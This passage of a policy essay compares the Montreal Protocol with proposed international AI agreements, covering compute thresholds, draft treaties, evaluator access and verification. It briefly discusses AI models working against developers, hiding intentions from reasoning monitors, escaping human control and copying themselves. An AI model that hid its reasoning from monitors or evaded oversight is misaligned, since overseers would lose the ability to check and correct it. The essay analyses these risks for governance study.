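- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
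- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the two before it, because clean test results and a clean record inside the company would be less reassuring if a model could hide its reasoning. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements with evaluators but argues that they fall short of this promise, because OpenAI gives each group only the access it thinks the work needs. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment than Altman's.

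### Three draft agreements

Researchers have proposed binding agreements that would leave less to companies' discretion. The three described here all limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that lets development continue under conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning work towards AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Finke asks how countries that have agreed to a limit should decide when to relax it.

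| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a threshold that AI safety institutes set and revise | Training above 10²² operations needs approval; above 10²⁴ it is illegal | Training above a fixed limit, with no figure given |
| Measured quantity | Training compute, perhaps with other measures | Training compute and the location and use of AI chips | Training compute |
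| Enforcement | States pause projects; chip tracking and inspections | Inspectors, sanctions and, if these fail, action to disrupt a project | Mainly the damage to a country's reputation |
| Condition for lifting limits | Institutes accept that a particular model's risk is tolerable | Years of success in alignment research, expert consensus, controls on misuse and a supervised global project | Conditions that a new body proposes and the parties accept within five years |

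Compute is a popular basis for AI limits because AI chips are expensive and few companies make them, so inspectors may be able to count them. But compute is a rough guide to danger. Scholefield and colleagues list earlier proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues would set their ban low enough to cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

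A fixed limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today could be matched in two years with 10²⁴, which would just fit under their ban. Scholefield and colleagues propose that the institutes revise the threshold. Scher and colleagues would also outlaw some AI research and use interviews and whistleblowers to detect it, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

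The conditional treaty depends most directly on the safety methods. Its institutes would have to be convinced that each large model is safe enough, yet Scholefield and colleagues say that nobody knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. They quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes would therefore have to either approve models on evidence they knew to be weak or take a strict view, which might stop most projects above the threshold.

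Scher and colleagues avoid that difficulty by starting with a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and their case depends on taking that risk seriously. They argue that governments must act before a dangerous model exists, because once it does, governments would have to control everyone who could run it. They accept that the halt, which could last for decades, would give up benefits, expand state surveillance and need political will that does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The new channel between the United States and China could become one of these measures.

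One objection is that a short pause might be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. This is a strong reason not to rely on the plan, but it does not show that the plan would fail.

Finke examines eight sets of earlier agreements, mostly on arms control and the environment, and finds that none specified an achievement that would end it. He compares several such conditions for an AI agreement. A period without AI accidents would be easy to check, but somebody could cause an accident to keep the limits in place, and safe behaviour by today's systems is weak evidence that more powerful ones will be safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness would be the most accurate guide, but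 harder for governments to verify.

He therefore recommends imposing the limit first and setting the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as it took to build the fastest-built large AI data centre.

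This plan does not assume that a safety method will be ready on time, but the limit may lapse if none is. Under Finke's wording, keeping the limit after five years requires a new agreement, so a country that wanted to resume development could refuse both the conditions and the extension. He suggests letting a smaller group of countries decide if unanimity looks unlikely.

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI had made a similar suggestion. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. Before passing a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people could still monitor the model.

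OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-20 chance would have a perplexity of 20, and lower scores are better. Perplexity reflects ability more closely than a count of operations does. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

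## How far the ozone case applies to international AI commitments

Governments that want to limit AI face a problem that the negotiators in Montreal also faced: what to require when nobody yet has a proven way to comply. Someone who thinks the ozone treaty shows how to handle it needs three premises:

1. Companies invest too little in safety methods while they can sell AI systems without them. A binding requirement with a date would make the methods worth developing.
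2. Early steps make later ones cheaper, because companies learn from them.
3. A leading company may gain from strict rules and so support them, either because it can comply before its rivals or because the rules bind those rivals too.

The ozone record gives uneven support to the idea that governments can agree on AI limits before safety methods are mature. Companies did far more research once they expected limits on CFCs. But the aerosol bans of the 1970s led to little new chemistry, so early steps seem to help mainly when companies expect stricter ones to follow. And DuPont didn't promise to stop making CFCs until after governments had signed the treaty, so the hope of commercial gain did not produce the first agreement by itself.

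The argument also needs a fourth premise, that companies can find a workable method if they look hard enough. A deadline gives them a reason to search, but it can't ensure that such a method exists.

### Who uses the precedent

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the fullest use of the ozone case for AI. They propose a single international organisation that would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI. As a precedent, they cite the world's move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology", and they add that unleaded petrol was also less competitive than leaded petrol until governments restricted leaded petrol. Yet they concede that "we currently lack substantial empirical evidence supporting safer architectures" for AI, and claim only that such designs seem possible in theory.

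Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, has since taken a harder line. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June 2026, he writes that there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI vastly smarter than people. He therefore calls for a prohibition, which he compares to nuclear controls. His reasoning implies that governments should act because there is no substitute, whereas the 2023 paper expressed hope of developing one.

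Others draw on the treaty's design without discussing substitutes. Josephine Schwab, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific things to measure. She would make some capability benchmarks legally binding and put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Aaron Scher, who helped draft the proposed ban on superintelligence, calls the Protocol an "interesting precedent" in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. He cautions that such precedents show only that countries have done similar things before, and that the proposed treaty would still be far from normal.

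Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a blog post about climate and social media rather than AI, states a bolder version of the first premise. It claims that what DuPont had called technically impossible became "technically straightforward" once regulation made CFCs unmarketable. This is too simple, because DuPont had already said in 1986 that substitutes would take about five years, and much of the hard work was still to be done.

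### Who rejects or ignores it

In September 2024, Tom Dlal marked the treaty's anniversary on the same forum by calling the agreement one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter replied that people are wrong to find it encouraging for AI, because ozone depletion was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few factories and very easy substitution. Another answered that a handful of companies in one country build the most advanced AI, so pausing them for a while would not be very hard either, though a pause might not make AI safe.

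One objection to applying the ozone case to AI is that substitutes for CFCs already existed when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. This was true for spray cans, but nobody was selling a substitute for use in car air conditioners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a more careful version of the objection, linking the treaty's success to alternatives that people could identify and noting that AI moves faster and involves more actors.

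Most people who look for precedents for international AI commitments choose something other than the ozone treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists models that scholars have drawn on for new AI institutions, including the UN's aviation agency, its climate science panel, the physics laboratory CERN and arms control agreements, but not the ozone treaty. The British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, cites nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Countries could give up chemical weapons without first finding a safer product to replace them, so those treaties offer little guidance on making commitments before the methods for meeting them are ready. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) discusses CFCs, but as a parallel to the environmental harm from data centres.

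### Whether there is a substitute to find

In 1987 HFC-134a was only at the first stage of readiness, meaning chemists had identified it as a promising compound. Some of today's AI safety methods are further along. Companies already use monitoring, containment and evaluations, though all three have known gaps.

Researchers dispute whether any method for AI much more capable than people has reached even the first stage. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Finke describes two candidate methods. One would extract the procedure a neural network has learned and prove mathematically that it meets safety requirements, but many developers treat this as unworkable. The other would explain a model's outputs through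 a complete list of the concepts it uses internally. Many researchers work on this but have not agreed on a test of success.

Chemists seeking CFC substitutes knew roughly where to look, since McLinden and Didion's screening suggested that they had not missed a whole family of refrigerants. There is no comparable survey of possible AI safety methods, so nobody can say how much of the search is left or whether it will succeed.

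The best reply is that experts in 1987 didn't foresee some of the most useful alternatives to CFCs either. Electronics makers asked for a new solvent, and many ended up with a soldering process that needed no cleaning. The equivalent for AI would be to get the benefits people want without building the dangerous kind of system. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest starting with narrow systems that work on particular scientific problems, such as developing new medicines.

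*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by three Berkeley professors, describes something closer to a CFC substitute. Under their proposal, chips that can train new frontier models would no longer be made, and chips that can only run approved models would replace them. Chips with a particular model built into the hardware already exist, but buyers have little use for them because newer models soon replace the one inside. If governments paused the training of new models, these chips would stay useful for longer and become more attractive.

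This is a good match for HFC-134a, a known product that could not compete until rules restricted its rival. But the chips would let people keep using existing AI, and would not make a more capable system safe. The Berkeley group is arguing for a pause, so its confidence that the plan would work deserves some caution.

How much the missing substitute matters therefore depends on what people want to keep. CFC users wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and were mostly indifferent to how they got them. Many AI users may feel the same about software or medical research. But a company or government that wants general AI smarter than any person cannot get it from a narrow system, so the commenter's objection still applies in that case.

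### What inspectors can count

The Montreal Protocol limited how many tonnes of listed chemicals each country could make and use. A country could comply by cutting those amounts, without proving that a replacement worked or was safe. Governments left the choice of replacement to companies and national safety regulators.

An AI agreement that required a proven safety method would need a much harder measurement. Developers have not agreed on what to measure. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but there is no common benchmark. Schwab wants binding benchmarks but accepts that rapid progress has made them difficult to set.

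Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to the tonnes used to measure CFCs. Opponents of an agreement doubt that anyone could check compliance. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a partisan commentary, objects that AI emits no gas for satellites to detect and that inspectors could not verify what companies in China were doing, so a deal would slow down only the United States.

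Scientists found illegal CFC-11 by measuring it in the air, but air sampling can't detect secretly trained AI models. Even for CFC-11, the measurements took years to expose the cheating. *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that some Chinese companies told investigators the banned chemical was in 70% or more of the country's insulating products.

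Large-scale AI training also leaves physical traces. The Berkeley professors estimate that going significantly beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Someone hiding a project on that scale would have to disguise it as ordinary commercial use. Inspectors would find it harder to track chips that companies already own, and the professors admit that a pause might fail without a thorough count of them.

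Computing power may be about as countable as CFCs were, but it has no equivalent of the treaty's ozone-depletion potentials, which converted each kilogram into a known amount of harm. A model trained with half as many operations, for example, is not half as dangerous.

This also changes what companies would invent in response to a limit. A company could escape the CFC limits by developing a chemical that did not harm ozone, which was what governments wanted. With a limit on computing power, a company could instead find a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, which would defeat the limit's purpose. The first premise assumes that restrictions push research in a useful direction, but a limit on computing power could push it in a harmful one.

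Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as methods improve. Finke raises the alternative of restricting dangerous abilities directly, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help. Such a rule would target the harm more closely, as the limits on CFCs did, but he notes that nobody can yet define levels of ability in a way that developers could not game.

### What the developers stand to lose

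CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that both are trying to dominate the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

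Still, companies could keep selling AI under a safety requirement, so they may be better compared with refrigerator makers, who kept selling refrigerators after they gave up CFC-12. A company with good safety methods could gain if its rivals had to match them. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported a slowdown in September 2026, which might suggest that leading companies see some advantage in common rules. Homeland Security News Wire asks whether the motive was safety or strategy. DuPont's history suggests that the two can be hard to separate, and that a company's support can help governments even when its motives are mixed.

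The AI companies resemble DuPont most closely in their fear of acting alone. DuPont wanted any new limit to bind its competitors too. Anthropic's revised policy and OpenAI's complaint about its own pause reflect the same worry. An international rule would remove that objection.

Two differences weaken the third premise, however. DuPont expected to sell HFC-134a as a product, at a higher price than the chemical it replaced. Companies don't usually sell safety methods separately, and a safer system may be worth less to customers. Hausenloy and colleagues call this a "safety tax", because an AI with more computing power and a live internet connection is more useful but less safe, and buyers in a competitive market would favour it. A rule could stop that competition, but the leading AI company would still lack the new, more profitable product that DuPont hoped for.

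Rules might also benefit the leading developer for the wrong reason. The Berkeley professors warn that a pause could make today's developers privileged monopolists, because no newcomer could train a competing model. Congress taxed away some of the CFC producers' windfall. An AI agreement that froze the market would probably need a similar measure. Otherwise, the companies it enriched would have a reason to keep the pause in place after a safety method was ready.

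### Different speeds

The original treaty spread its CFC cuts over almost a decade from the first limit and scheduled reviews at least every four years. Finke argues that this pace suited ozone loss, which was slow and roughly steady, but would not suit AI, which he describes as fast and exponential.

A fixed limit on computing power could lose most of its effect before its next review. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls by a factor of 81 over a four-year review period. Finke also cites an estimate that China's best models trail America's by about seven months. Even an adjustment, the Montreal Protocol's quickest tool, took six months to bind countries after formal notification, on top of the time needed to negotiate it.

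AI researchers can also test things faster, but this helps only if the tests measure what matters. Developers can evaluate a new model in days or weeks, whereas PAFT's long-term studies of cancer in rats took years. However, the quick tests are the ones that miss problems, as OpenAI found with its long-task model in July 2026.

A better reply is to accept the difference and change the order. The Vienna Convention began with research and left limits for later, whereas Finke would start with limits. This makes sense for a fast-moving technology because limits give researchers time. But it also asks governments to accept the burden of limits before they have agreed on the danger. In the ozone talks, the countries that doubted the science would have refused to do so.

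### When the method is late, or causes new harm

If a CFC substitute was late, the treaty could allow an exemption with little harm to the ozone layer, because the harm grew with the tonnage of CFCs released. Asthma inhalers, for example, used so little CFC that governments could wait for a substitute.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol were patient with countries that broke its rules, partly because delays did limited harm. If a country was two years late, it added some chlorine to the air, but the ozone layer could still recover. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) explains that countries report their own failures to a committee of ten parties, which can give them more time and help them comply.

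With the most capable AI, a single exempt system might carry most of the risk. If a developer received an exemption because it could not show that its system was safe, the exemption would remove the protection in the one case that needed it. Grey and Segerie also point out that people could not learn from a mistake that ended in human extinction. Trial and error, which worked well for circuit boards, would be a poor way to find out whether such a system was safe.

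This objection is much weaker for ordinary harms. If an AI system gives some customers bad advice or writes insecure software, a regulator can limit its use, wait for a fix and compensate those affected, much as the Montreal Protocol's parties dealt with inhalers. A treaty can also exempt an activity and still apply safety controls to it. The Berkeley professors suggest internationally run research sites where scientists could use training chips for declared purposes. Such a site would resemble an essential-use exemption with on-site inspection. The Montreal Protocol's record is a reason to keep such exemptions narrow, since scientists now find that exempt feedstocks leak enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery. One of those scientists, quoted by MIT, says feedstocks are now almost the only reason anyone still makes these chemicals.

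A substitute that arrives on time can still do harm that nobody tested for. Hausenloy and colleagues describe HFCs as safer without mentioning that they warm the climate, but they identify a similar risk in their own plan. Researchers might make AI more controllable by getting the same ability from a smaller, less opaque model. If that technique became public, other developers could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful.

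Reasoning monitors could fail in a different way. If training against a monitor teaches a model to hide its intentions, the method damages the evidence people use to check whether the method works.

Scientists knew early that HFCs warm the climate, and the later delay in acting was political. People might get no comparable warning about a model that has learned to hide its reasoning, so a review years later could come too late to help. An AI standard should therefore cover more than one kind of harm from the start, even though nobody can list them all.

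### A date or a gate

Some of these objections apply much more strongly to one kind of rule than another. A dated phase-out, like the 1987 treaty, tightens restrictions on fixed dates whether or not substitutes are ready. A gate forbids something from the start until someone has proved a method. Scher and colleagues propose a gate, since their halt would last until AI development can proceed without the risks they describe. Hunt does too, and wants work on superintelligence to wait for scientific consensus and public support.

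In 1989, President Bush said America would give up CFCs by 2000 if safe substitutes were available. Under that condition, CFC use would have continued by default until someone proved that a substitute was safe. Many AI pledges could work the same way in practice, because a developer that judges its own evidence can usually find some reason to continue.

Deadlines work for methods that exist but that companies have not fully adopted. Governments could require outside evaluators, secure computers or monitoring of internal use by a set date and be fairly confident that companies would comply. But governments cannot set a deadline for a discovery. If a law said that superintelligent systems must be provably safe by 2030, developers could legally build unsafe ones until then. If no one had found a proof by 2030, governments would have to shut down systems that people had come to rely on.

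The CFC phase-out shows how hard that would be. As the deadline approached, the US government asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for another year because it was worried about car owners. A gate avoids that pressure because nobody yet owns the forbidden product. Its weakness is the test for opening it. Finke warns that companies would put great effort into passing the test whether or not they had solved the underlying problem, and that others might work to keep the gate shut after the danger had passed. Methyl bromide producers and growers lobbied successfully for exemptions from that chemical's phase-out under a loosely worded test.

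The table sets out how four features of the ozone treaty would carry over.

| Ozone lesson | With a dated requirement | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Partial first steps | Carries over well, starting with methods that already exist | Works for counting chips and reporting; a partial ban may miss the dangerous systems |
| Scheduled review | Carries over, but reviews must be much more frequent | Useful for judging new evidence; what happens if countries disagree matters more |
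| Expert feasibility panels | Carries over: can companies comply by this date? | Harder: is this system safe enough to allow? |
| Trade restrictions | Carries over through chips and access to markets | Carries over in the same way, but cannot replace agreement between the leading countries |

Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the ozone talks, later described the treaty as "start and strengthen", according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. Limited cuts built confidence, and governments then agreed to further cuts. An AI agreement could start with registration of large training runs, which scientists recommended in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The Korea Times likewise suggests moving from voluntary pledges to binding rules and eventually an international enforcement body.

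A gradual start is riskier when the danger may come from one very capable system. Halving CFC production halved the new damage, but a treaty that stopped half of the attempts to build a dangerous AI might achieve very little. Hausenloy and colleagues offer a way to combine a gradual start with a strict limit. Training runs above a lower threshold would need reports and audits, and runs above a higher one would be illegal by default. Governments could phase in the lower threshold's requirements on set dates and tighten them as companies learned, while runs above the higher threshold stayed illegal by default.

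The treaty's voting rule may be more useful than its review dates. The 50% cut would go ahead unless a very large majority cancelled it, so a stalemate favoured the ozone layer. The same rule for a gate would keep it shut until a large majority agreed to open it. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, the limits lapse after five years if the parties reach no agreement. He accepts this partly because countries may refuse to join an agreement they might never be able to leave. He also admits that a known expiry date has a drawback, since developers who expect the limits to end can spend the last years preparing to advance rapidly afterwards.

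Expert panels would help with either kind of rule but would answer different questions. The Stimson Center notes that the ozone experts presented options without advising on policy and did not speak for governments or industry. They mainly answered practical questions, such as whether a factory could make reliable circuit boards without CFC-113, which an engineer could test by making some. A panel deciding whether an AI system may go ahead might have to estimate the chance that it would cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years. Finke expects governments to disagree with such a panel, or to resent handing it the decision, so he considers narrower questions that experts could settle.

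It may also be hard to find the right members for a similar AI panel. The first technology panel left out CFC producers and relied on engineers from companies that wanted to stop using the chemicals. In AI, most of the people who know the largest models work for the companies that build them, and there is no large group of expert users trying to stop using them. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research are the nearest equivalent, though they depend on developers for access.

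Trade restrictions could be stronger for AI than they were for CFCs, because the chip supply chain is narrow. The IDAIS scientists would let countries sell to global markets only if their domestic rules met international standards, and Schwab suggests using market access or legal liability in the same way. Scher and colleagues' proposal goes much further than the ozone treaty did. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that countries could respond to outsiders with sanctions and asset restrictions and, if those failed, with narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A CFC factory in a country outside the treaty never justified such measures, because its output did limited harm.

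The consequences of being outside a treaty may matter more than the wording of its exit clause. Finke observes that the Montreal Protocol and the Paris climate agreement have almost identical rules on withdrawal. The United States has used the Paris clause twice, but no country has used the Montreal one. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have faced trade restrictions, whereas leaving Paris brought no such penalty. But phasing out CFCs was also far cheaper than phasing out fossil fuels, so the trade rules don't fully explain why no country left.

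Such penalties work on countries that need something from the members. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. If an AI treaty applied the same threshold to computing capacity, the United States could meet it alone, and all other countries together could not. China's share would still be large enough to undermine any agreement it did not join.

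Trade rules could therefore help bring in third countries after Washington and Beijing had agreed, but could not produce that agreement. Chatham House (2026) doubts that better-designed rules could produce it either, because rivals cannot trust each other to accept limits on military uses. It suggests that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from doing nothing is too great. For ozone, governments reached that point after scientists found that a hole had already formed, while the ozone layer could still recover.
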